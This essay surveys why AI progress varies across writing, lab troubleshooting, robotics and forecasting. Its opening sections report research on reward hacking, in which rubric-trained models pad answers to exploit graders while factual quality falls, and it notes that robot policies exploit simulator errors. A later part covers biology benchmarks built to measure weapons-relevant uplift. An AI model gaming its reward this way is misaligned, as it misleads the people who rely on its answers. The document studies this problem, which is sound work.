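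In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in medicine. They trained a small model against rubrics, then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before the training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

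Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. In the rubrics they analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It's much harder to list every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. This only partly resembles the tacit-knowledge explanation, because anyone could have added a criterion about length.

Adding up the criteria also causes some of the damage, because easy points can make up for missing the most important one, as with the lighthouse openings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had written and the training hadn't used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. When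 the grader instead gave one overall score based on the same training criteria, the score on the physicians' criteria fell only to 36.7.

In writing, by contrast, the comparable measure rose by 16.0 points, and two model judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not settle why, but suggests that a model may work extra material into a story but only append such material to medical advice. Another possible explanation is that model judges are less strict than expert readers. Only a blind test with experts could distinguish between these explanations.

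### Could the verifiability explanation still be wrong?

Rubrics could make the verifiability explanation impossible to refute. If a rubric-trained model writes better, the explanation's defenders can say that the rubric made writing checkable, and if it doesn't, that the rubric was a poor check. The definition of a rubric also doesn't clearly separate rubrics from answer keys, since Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary answer key is a rubric with one criterion.

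*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) attributes Kimi K2's good writing to its rubrics, and notes that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored about the same in English literature as models without reasoning training. The verifiability explanation can account for both results, but only because we already know how each model turned out.

A defender can reply that we can measure a checker's quality before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with their panel of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B did so on 4.8% and 5.5%. They then trained a model with each grader. By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the newly earned credits in medicine and 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rates stayed between 15% and 28%.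 The grader that made more of these errors before training was therefore also the one that the model exploited more.

But the medical model that lost 78.4% of the comparisons judged without a rubric had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader. A grader can apply a rubric accurately even if the rubric describes a good answer poorly, so the rubric needs a separate test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the medical reward by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Those two numbers would have been enough to forecast trouble in medicine, but less helpful for writing, where the rubrics also rewarded unrequested material and the results still improved.

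A better test for writing would start with pairs of passages that experts have compared blind, and count how often the rubric ranks each pair as the experts did. Some passages should be written to fool the grader, because a model in training will find such tricks. *Reward Engine* (2026) already tests rewards against counterexamples before using them, though for agents that use software tools. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) checks whether a rubric gives a dishonest answer to an unanswerable question a higher score than an honest one.

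If that measurement were published in advance, the verifiability explanation would make a testable forecast. Training against rubrics that closely match expert judgment should produce fast gains, as judged by a new group of experts, and training against rubrics that match it poorly should not. The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that nobody will manage to write a rubric that matches closely. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes one way to try, in which a model studies an expert evaluator's verdicts on short stories and turns them into a rubric for a weaker grader. If such a rubric matched the experts' judgment well but they still saw no improvement in the trained model's stories, the result would cast serious doubt on the verifiability explanation.

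## Laboratory protocol troubleshooting

The written instructions for an experiment, called a protocol, mostly describe what to do when everything works. When an experiment fails, a scientist has to work out which of many small things went wrong, and having seen the same failure before helps a great deal. Journals rarely publish failed runs, and an experienced scientist may recognize a problem without being able to say how, so troubleshooting is the standard example of tacit knowledge in science.

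The veteran who advised Toner's husband worked in the same German laboratory, but he could in theory have looked over the equipment on a video call. His advice would then have counted as a task people can do remotely, although it drew on 40 or 50 years of hands-on experience.

The tacit-knowledge explanation forecasts slow progress for a model that learns protocol troubleshooting from text alone. The verifiability and data explanations also forecast slow progress here, so fast progress would be evidence against all three.

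### Written tests

Much of the evidence comes from AI developers, who test how well models troubleshoot to find out whether they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. An answer gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

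The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except colleagues and language models. Images don't explain the low scores. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions in the full test need images, and experts scored 21.1% on the rest.

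All-or-nothing scoring understates how often the experts judge individual statements correctly. If a typical question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 81% of statements correctly would get only 23% of questions right (0.81⁷ ≈ 0.23), close to the experts' average. Under the same assumptions, a model would need to judge 92% of statements correctly to score 56%, as GPT-6 Astra does.

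METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on test questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, Anthropic's models scored between 40% and 57%, according to a summary on the hugobowne site. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model that September, lists 58% for that model and 59% for the earlier Mythos 5. Scores have barely moved since April, though they are far above the experts' average. Small differences mean little because developers use different versions of the test.

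OpenAI's system card for Astra, also from September, reports results on the VCT and three other troubleshooting tests. Astra declined to answer some questions for safety reasons, so the last column counts those refusals as correct, which gives an upper bound on its score.

| Test | Questions | Expert benchmark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
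| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the benchmark is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others. For Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

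ProtocolQA comes from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests by the research group FutureHouse. Each question presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder.

The last two tests were meant to have answers that no one could look up. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tacit-knowledge questions so that only people who had tried a protocol or knew the right researchers would know the answers, and they never published the questions. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out protocols they had used themselves, and those who started from a published version had to change several steps.

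Astra therefore beat strong experts on protocols that aren't online and lost to them on protocols that are widely published. The tacit-knowledge and data explanations would both predict the reverse. Part of the reason may be that experts know the common protocols well, and the samples were small, with 19 experts taking one test and 12 the other. Scoring may matter too, since a model can suggest a reasonable fix that isn't the one in the answer key. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor, ProtocolQA2, designed with this problem in mind. It tells models to name one error because they tend to suggest several.

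ProtocolQA2 has 125 questions on longer protocols, some of them unpublished. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.0% with tools such as web search. ProtoPilot, a system built for protocols, scored 63.2%, a difference of one or two questions.

Progress has been uneven across the tests. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 already reported a score of 81.7% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the tacit-knowledge questions, while every model scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA. Astra still scores below the experts on that test. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have reached the highest scores these tests can usefully measure.

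Refusals make the tacit-knowledge score hard to interpret. The two percentages imply that Astra declined about 16 of the 60 questions and got about 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. That result also fits poorly with the commercial-effort explanation, because developers train models to withhold some of this material and the models still learned it. But developers want models to be good at biology in general, and skill at ordinary laboratory work probably transfers to virology.

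### Trials at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks, with a goal for each but no protocol or teaching. All could search the web and watch videos, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time.

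The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

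Zhang and colleagues ran a written counterpart using many of the same models. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from several biology tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the web. The table compares their results on the VCT with those at the bench:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +2.0 |
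| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +0.6 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.3 |

AI helped much more on written tests than in lab work. With AI, people who had never studied virology did slightly better on the VCT than the virologists. A novice can copy a model's answer into a written test, but in the lab someone still has to carry it out.

The small effect surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and they expected 30% of the group without AI to succeed. Perhaps, after years of doing this work, they forget how much they had to learn.

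The details of the trial don't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation very well, although the trial can appear to support it. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the group without AI managed it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. The models did poorly at helping people assemble DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials, even though that knowledge is explicit and a computer can check much of it.

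Models have improved since then, but Anthropic's expert testers still found Mythos 5.1 giving quantities that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. In a trial described in the same summary of Anthropic's April results, people who planned virology work on paper with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Even one critical failure may be enough to ruin a real experiment.

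AI has done better at the bench when working with trained scientists. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* describes work by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a DNA-cloning procedure. Several rounds of laboratory tests confirmed that new ideas from the model worked. But improving a procedure is different from finding out why one failed, because a model can improve a procedure by proposing many changes and keeping whichever works best.

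Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports on LabOS, a system that watches the user's work and gives advice. After junior scientists trained with it for a week, a professor on the project couldn't tell their results on one procedure from an expert's. The junior scientists weren't complete beginners, and the training itself may partly explain their results.

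### Two readings of the high written scores

One reading is that troubleshooting depends less on tacit knowledge than people supposed. Scientists mention failures in theses, methods sections and online forums, and a model trained on these could assemble advice that no single document contains. The scores on unpublished protocols support this reading, because the model can't have memorized the answers. The experts' low scores also fit, since one virologist will have seen only a small share of the ways experiments fail.

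The other reading is that the tests measure only the part of the skill that can be written down. An expert has to put each problem into words, so the test leaves out whatever the expert can't express. The expert also does some of the troubleshooting for the model. In ProtocolQA2, for example, the expert plants an error that would clearly spoil the result and then describes what happened. *K-Bench* (2026) mentions another test, BioLP-bench, that also uses planted errors. A scientist facing a real failure doesn't know whether it has one cause or three, or which of the day's observations matter.

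Each reading is probably right about a different part of the skill. The German scientist's advice would also have been in words, so he could express at least some of his knowledge once he saw the problem, even if he would never have written it down. The written tests seem to measure this part well, but they don't measure whether he would notice something odd on the screen or whether his younger colleague could carry out the advice.

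Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That suggests demonstrations convey something that text leaves out. But videos are also recorded data, so a defender of the data explanation could say the models had learned from the wrong kind of data.

Repeating the Active Site trial with newer models might not settle the question, because novices can fail for several reasons. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. Even on written tests, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so poor use of AI may explain some of the disappointing lab result. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. A result near 7% would fit either explanation. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. That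 result would make it much harder to argue that the models know only the written part.

A better trial would use skilled technicians and experiments that had failed without planted errors. Some technicians would get advice from an experienced specialist by video, some from a model that saw the same video, and some from nobody. The trial would measure how often the next attempt worked. If the model's advice worked about as often as the specialist's, the knowledge would be less tacit than people thought. If the model matched the specialist on written descriptions of the same failures but did much worse at the bench, the written tests would be missing the tacit part. The technician and the specialist could also each describe every failure in writing. If the model did well only with the specialist's descriptions, its weakness would be in picking out the relevant details.

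### Slow and expensive checks

The verifiability explanation can account for the gap between written troubleshooting and bench work without appealing to tacit knowledge. A written question with a planted error has an answer key, so a developer can check a model's answer in seconds. A real experiment also gives a clear answer, since a machine can count living cells or read a DNA sequence, but getting that answer takes someone days or weeks. The explanation therefore predicts fast progress on written troubleshooting and slow progress at the bench, which is roughly what has happened.

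According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is about $12,000 per participant. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Most of the money went to studying people, so training a model on laboratory results would cost less per attempt. But it would still be far too slow to allow the millions of attempts that a developer can run on code.

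Automation will make some experiments easier to check. Toner notes that in parts of materials science, machines can already mix a compound and measure its properties. But automation also removes the need for skilled hands, so fast progress there wouldn't show whether slow checks or tacit knowledge had been the obstacle. A better test would compare procedures that people do by hand and find about equally hard to learn, where some give a result the same day and others take weeks. AI's advice should improve faster on the same-day procedures if slow checks are the main obstacle, and at about the same rate on both if tacit knowledge is.

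## Robotics with and without good simulators

A robot that learns by practice is slowed, like laboratory work by hand, by the time and physical equipment each attempt takes. A simulator, a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move, removes this delay wherever its physics is accurate enough. Such a simulator meets Karpathy's three conditions for a practice environment: a developer can run as many attempts as the computers allow, restart each one instantly, and score it automatically, because the program contains the exact position of every object.

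Simulators model walking well but model cloth, food and cluttered drawers badly. The verifiability explanation therefore forecasts slow progress on tasks involving those objects and fast progress on walking, even though hardly anyone has recorded what a robot's motors should do at each step. The data explanation makes the same forecasts if simulated attempts count as data, and otherwise forecasts slow progress on all of these tasks.

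### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. For walking it can be a small neural network. Developers usually move one from a simulator to a real robot roughly as follows:

1. The developer builds a digital copy of the robot, with the weight of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor.
2. Thousands of copies practice at once. Many times a second, the policy reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body, then sets a target for each joint.
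3. The simulator scores each copy for staying upright and keeping to the requested speed, and restarts any copy that falls. The scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.
4. Between attempts the developer randomly varies the physics, such as the grip of the floor, the robot's weight and the delay in its sensors.
5. The developer tries the policy in a second simulator, which can reveal habits that only worked because of a quirk in the first.
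6. The developer installs the policy on the real robot. If it fails, the developer measures how the real movement differed, corrects the simulator and trains again.

The random variation in step 4, known as domain randomization, changes what training aims for. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score across many slightly different worlds:

J(π) = average of R(π, ξ) over random draws of ξ

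Here π is the policy, ξ is one set of physical properties, and R is the policy's score with those properties. The developer doesn't need to know the exact grip of a real floor if it lies within the range the policy practiced on. If the coefficient of friction varied from 0.4 to 1.2 in practice runs, a tiled floor at 0.6 should cause no trouble, but a wet one at 0.2 might. The developer could widen the range, but a policy that also has to handle ice may learn to shuffle cautiously on every surface.

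Randomly varying a simulator's parameters can make up for wrong numbers but not for wrong equations. If a simulator treats a towel as a stiff sheet, no choice of weight or friction will make it crumple properly. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a towel can fold in endless ways, and pinching it a centimeter further along changes all the folds. Tight fits are also difficult because an error of a fraction of a millimeter can decide whether a part slides in or jams. A policy can learn to exploit such errors, much as a writing model exploits a biased grader. A poor simulator therefore provides a check that is fast and easy to run but often wrong.

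### Walking

Training a robot to walk in simulation now takes very little time. Hugging Face's *nanoG1* describes one developer's policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The policy learned to walk in simulation in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics chip, without demonstrations or recordings of people. The first version took 6.1 hours, and the developer made training 375 times faster in six days by improving the simulator and the learning method. Hugging Face's *Go2+Z1 Walking Policy (V1, state-only PPO)* trained 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot in parallel. Even at real-time speed, that simulation would supply 171 days of practice every hour.

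Both developers tested their policies in simulation. Policies trained in simulation can also work on real robots. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a humanoid controller from Nvidia and its collaborators that learned in simulation and then ran on a real robot without further training. An operator can direct it with a joystick, a headset or a recording of someone's movements.

These results count against the data explanation if "data" means only recordings of real movement. They also count against the tacit-knowledge explanation, because few skills are harder to put into words than balance, and the G1 policy learned it without any human example. The index that scores every physical task zero for reinforcement learning therefore leaves out one of the method's clearest successes. But walking is repetitive, and the robot mostly touches only the floor, so good simulators may not be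 the only reason for the fast progress.

### Handling objects and the data gap

Progress with hands has been slower. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a single model that could control an entire humanoid. But Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that its dexterity still lagged.

The best-known argument that data is the obstacle comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ambi Robotics. His *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) compares robot data with the data used to train large vision-language models. Goldberg's *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* explains that the 100,000-year figure comes from converting the words and images in those models' training data into time. Someone who read 240 words a minute without a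 break would read about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years.

Developers can get more robot data from simulation, from videos of people, and from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Goldberg prefers to collect it from robots already doing paid work. Ambi's machines have sorted 100 million packages and recorded 200,000 hours of data, or about 23 years of continuous operation. That still leaves a gap of more than 4,000-fold, and nearly all of the data comes from one kind of job.

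Despite the gap, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are among those who expect humanoids to follow the path of language models within a few years, according to The Robot Report. The estimate is also weak as a forecast because it assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text. A robot model can instead start from a language model, as Google's RT-2 did in 2023. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that RT-2 needed only 130,000 robot demonstrations on top of what it had learned from text and images.

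A robot can learn a single task from far less data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who set challenges that he thought would require a sense of touch, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both within months using only cameras, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times. At a minute each, 500 demonstrations would take just over eight hours. Peanut butter is hard to simulate, so the verifiability explanation did not predict this success. The data explanation fits better, because the robots improved once people had recorded demonstrations. Goldberg's gap may still matter for a robot that has to do thousands of tasks nobody has demonstrated.

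Whether collecting more data is worthwhile depends on how quickly errors fall as data grows. In Majumdar's formula, when data is the limit, the error above the floor is proportional to 1/D^β. If β were 0.3, a value used here only for illustration, ten times the data would halve that error, and closing a 4,000-fold gap would cut it to about a twelfth. To measure β, a company would have to train the same model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of data and compare failures on the same tasks, so a large total such as Ambi's isn't enough to estimate it.

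Google DeepMind released its newest robot model in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity and reliability. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order, with 96% success. Google didn't disclose the number of trials. If there were only 25, that result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 80%. The task is also at the easier end of manipulation because brackets are rigid. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow and transferring liquids, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the baseline's.

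### Language models that control robots

Robot tasks test transfer in general language models, which their developers built mainly for text, code and computer use. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated G1 humanoid with a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with changes to the room, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

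Every model walked to its goal every time. Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The perfect walking probably owes little to the language models. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly and do much better when they supervise a pretrained controller. It concluded that they can't control humanoids without such a controller. The piano and abacus tasks are better evidence of transfer, because the model has to work out the answer and then write code that moves a hand to the right places.

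The sim-to-real gap can't explain the failures with dishes and laundry, because the test was run entirely in simulation. The failures also don't count against the verifiability explanation, because the simulator was used to score finished models, and five practice attempts are not comparable to the training that produced the G1's walking policy. A fair test of that explanation would first train the models on laundry in the simulator.

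Tests on real robots show a similar split. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. A gain of that size, about 1.1 in log-odds, would take three years on the text-based tasks in Mertens and colleagues' survey. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model in this test to tie a knot and the first to unfold a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Robot models in general still do clearly worse with soft objects, tools and complicated contact.

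#### Transfer or targeted training?

If these gains came from transfer, models that code better should also control robots better, because they control robots by writing code. They mostly do. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two skills across 21 language models. But the newest leaders are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than predicted on Playground's index, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher. A 400-point lead on the index means ten-to-one odds of scoring higher on the same benchmark, so these gaps correspond to odds of about nine to one and three to one. Adding a measure of general ability to the prediction hardly changes the gaps.

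Playground's researchers suspect that developers have started training these models specifically for robots, which would favor the commercial-effort explanation. Little independent evidence supports this so far. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes office work, coding, computer use and cybersecurity, and has no section on robots. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) says OpenAI shifted robotics staff toward general models, but it appeared three days before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so the move probably came too late to affect the model.

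The gains could also have transferred from a skill that coding tests don't measure. Williams points out that people tried GPT-6 Astra on robots because it had become much better at 3D modeling. Playground could check this by adding a 3D modeling score to its prediction. Transfer would be the more likely cause if Astra's lead then disappeared, and targeted training would be more likely if the lead stayed the same.

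Speed is a separate limit. Astra pauses for seconds to think about its next movement. When someone had it directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds. At that rate, a two-second pause means 100 missed commands. MIT's *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that such delays can be overcome, and a small policy trained in simulation can already handle balance while the language model plans.

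On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes one in ten. Each success takes about half an hour and $115. Playground projects that the share will reach nine in ten within a year if progress continues at its pace since September, but only about a quarter if it continues at the pace of the past two years. The higher projection is based on less than three months of results.

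### A matched pair of tasks

Comparing walking with handling objects can't distinguish between the explanations, because the two differ in much more than how well they can be simulated. A better test would compare two manipulation tasks with similar recorded data and commercial demand, only one of which can be simulated well. Packing hard boxes and packing soft bags of clothes might be such a pair. The same warehouses pay for both, a person takes about as long to do each, and a developer could record 500 demonstrations of each with the same robot.

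The developer would first train a policy for each task on the demonstrations alone, then give both policies the same amount of practice in a simulator. The developer would then measure how much each policy had improved on real robots, in log-odds. Measuring improvement matters because bags may simply be harder to pack. If the verifiability explanation is right, the gain should be clearly larger for boxes. Under the other four explanations, the gains should be similar, unless simulated attempts count as data under the data explanation.

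A third policy could deal with that exception. It would train on the same simulated attempts at packing boxes but without their scores, so it could learn how boxes move but not which attempts succeeded. If it improved as much as the policy that had the scores, the simulator helped mainly by supplying data. If it improved much less, the simulator helped mainly by checking attempts automatically.

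## Event forecasting and clinical outcomes

Event forecasting and medicine both have a reputation for being hard to verify, but the phrase covers three different problems:

1. The answer comes late. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse in 2045 will turn out right or wrong, but not for nearly two decades.
2. The answer is noisy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one.
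3. No answer ever comes. A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered anyway, and nobody can go back and withhold the drug.

The result of an eclipse forecast arrives late but has almost no noise. A coin toss gives an immediate, noisy result. Forecasting an election involves both delay and noise, and choosing a treatment can involve all three problems. According to the verifiability explanation, each problem slows progress. However, developers can get around delay much more easily than the other two.

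### Scoring a forecast, and what noise does to training

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given for event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a ceasefire that happens, 30% to a strike that doesn't and 60% to a merger that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.163.

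On average, honest probabilities score best. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 90% has 0.25, where lower is better. But the overconfident forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. It would take about 84 such questions for the honest forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. The same problem arises when training a model, because a single outcome often rewards the worse forecast.

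Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used school mathematics to test the effect of noisy rewards separately from that of delayed ones. He trained a small model on word problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version based the reward on the right answer. A second treated each answer as a probability, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for being close to that result. A third rewarded only the correct format. The model got about 75% of the problems right after training on true answers, 65% after training on noisy ones and 67.5% after training on format alone. Every reward arrived immediately, so noise alone had removed the benefit of training on the answers.

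In October 2026 Levy added a note that weakens this result. His training method divided each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this step can push a model toward the wrong probabilities, and their own model forecast worse when they used it. Some of the damage Levy blamed on noise may therefore have come from his training method.

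Levy also tried replacing outcomes with prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. A price is much less noisy than a single outcome, and small models trained this way matched the market better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this reward gives a model no credit for being right when the market is wrong.

### Practicing on the past

A language model has no information about events after its training data ends unless someone supplies it. A developer can therefore ask the model to forecast events that have already happened since then, show it only news from before each event, and score its forecasts immediately.

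In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Questions that ask for a name reduce noise, because a model that reasons badly will often guess a yes-or-no answer correctly but seldom a name. After training on the questions, a model with 8 billion parameters became competitive with much larger ones. In a separate experiment, results kept improving as the researchers added questions.

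Ye and colleagues had a model practice on each event several times, forecasting it from different dates with only the news available by each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts and worked better than using one date per event. It can't remove much noise, though, because a surprising outcome distorts every forecast of that event. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores look high because the questions have several possible answers and the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

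In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a small model to search for its own evidence. The model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The difference in scores is too small to rank the two models on 265 test questions.

#### How leaks spoil the practice

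Practice on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. On 93 questions with such a page, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with serious leaks. The first score is barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

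Some leaks are easy to miss. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles listed related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Omissions can also leak answers. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which settled a question about whether one would start by 2024.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. If a company closes, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so someone who builds questions from later news will rarely ask about it. The existence of a question about a company therefore hints that the company survived.

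A leaked answer replaces a slow, reliable check on forecasts with a fast one that rewards the wrong skill, as a biased grader does for writing. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model on questions without removing the leaks, it got worse at forecasting. Instead of search engines, they used frozen monthly copies of the news, cut off a month before each question was resolved.

Past questions also can't help much with distant events, so delay remains an obstacle to forecasting them. A model whose data ended a year ago can practice only on forecasts up to a year ahead. To practice on forecasts twenty years ahead, it would need training data that ended twenty years ago, which would exclude most of the text on the internet.

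### AI and the best human forecasters in late 2026

Tournaments about future events avoid leaks altogether. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its ten top-ranked bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots can't see. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question for each season with such a comparison. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

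| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros led every time, but by summer 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The best individuals may still have an edge. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in the combined summer ranking, down from nine of the top ten in spring. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest between people and bots, on August 20. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

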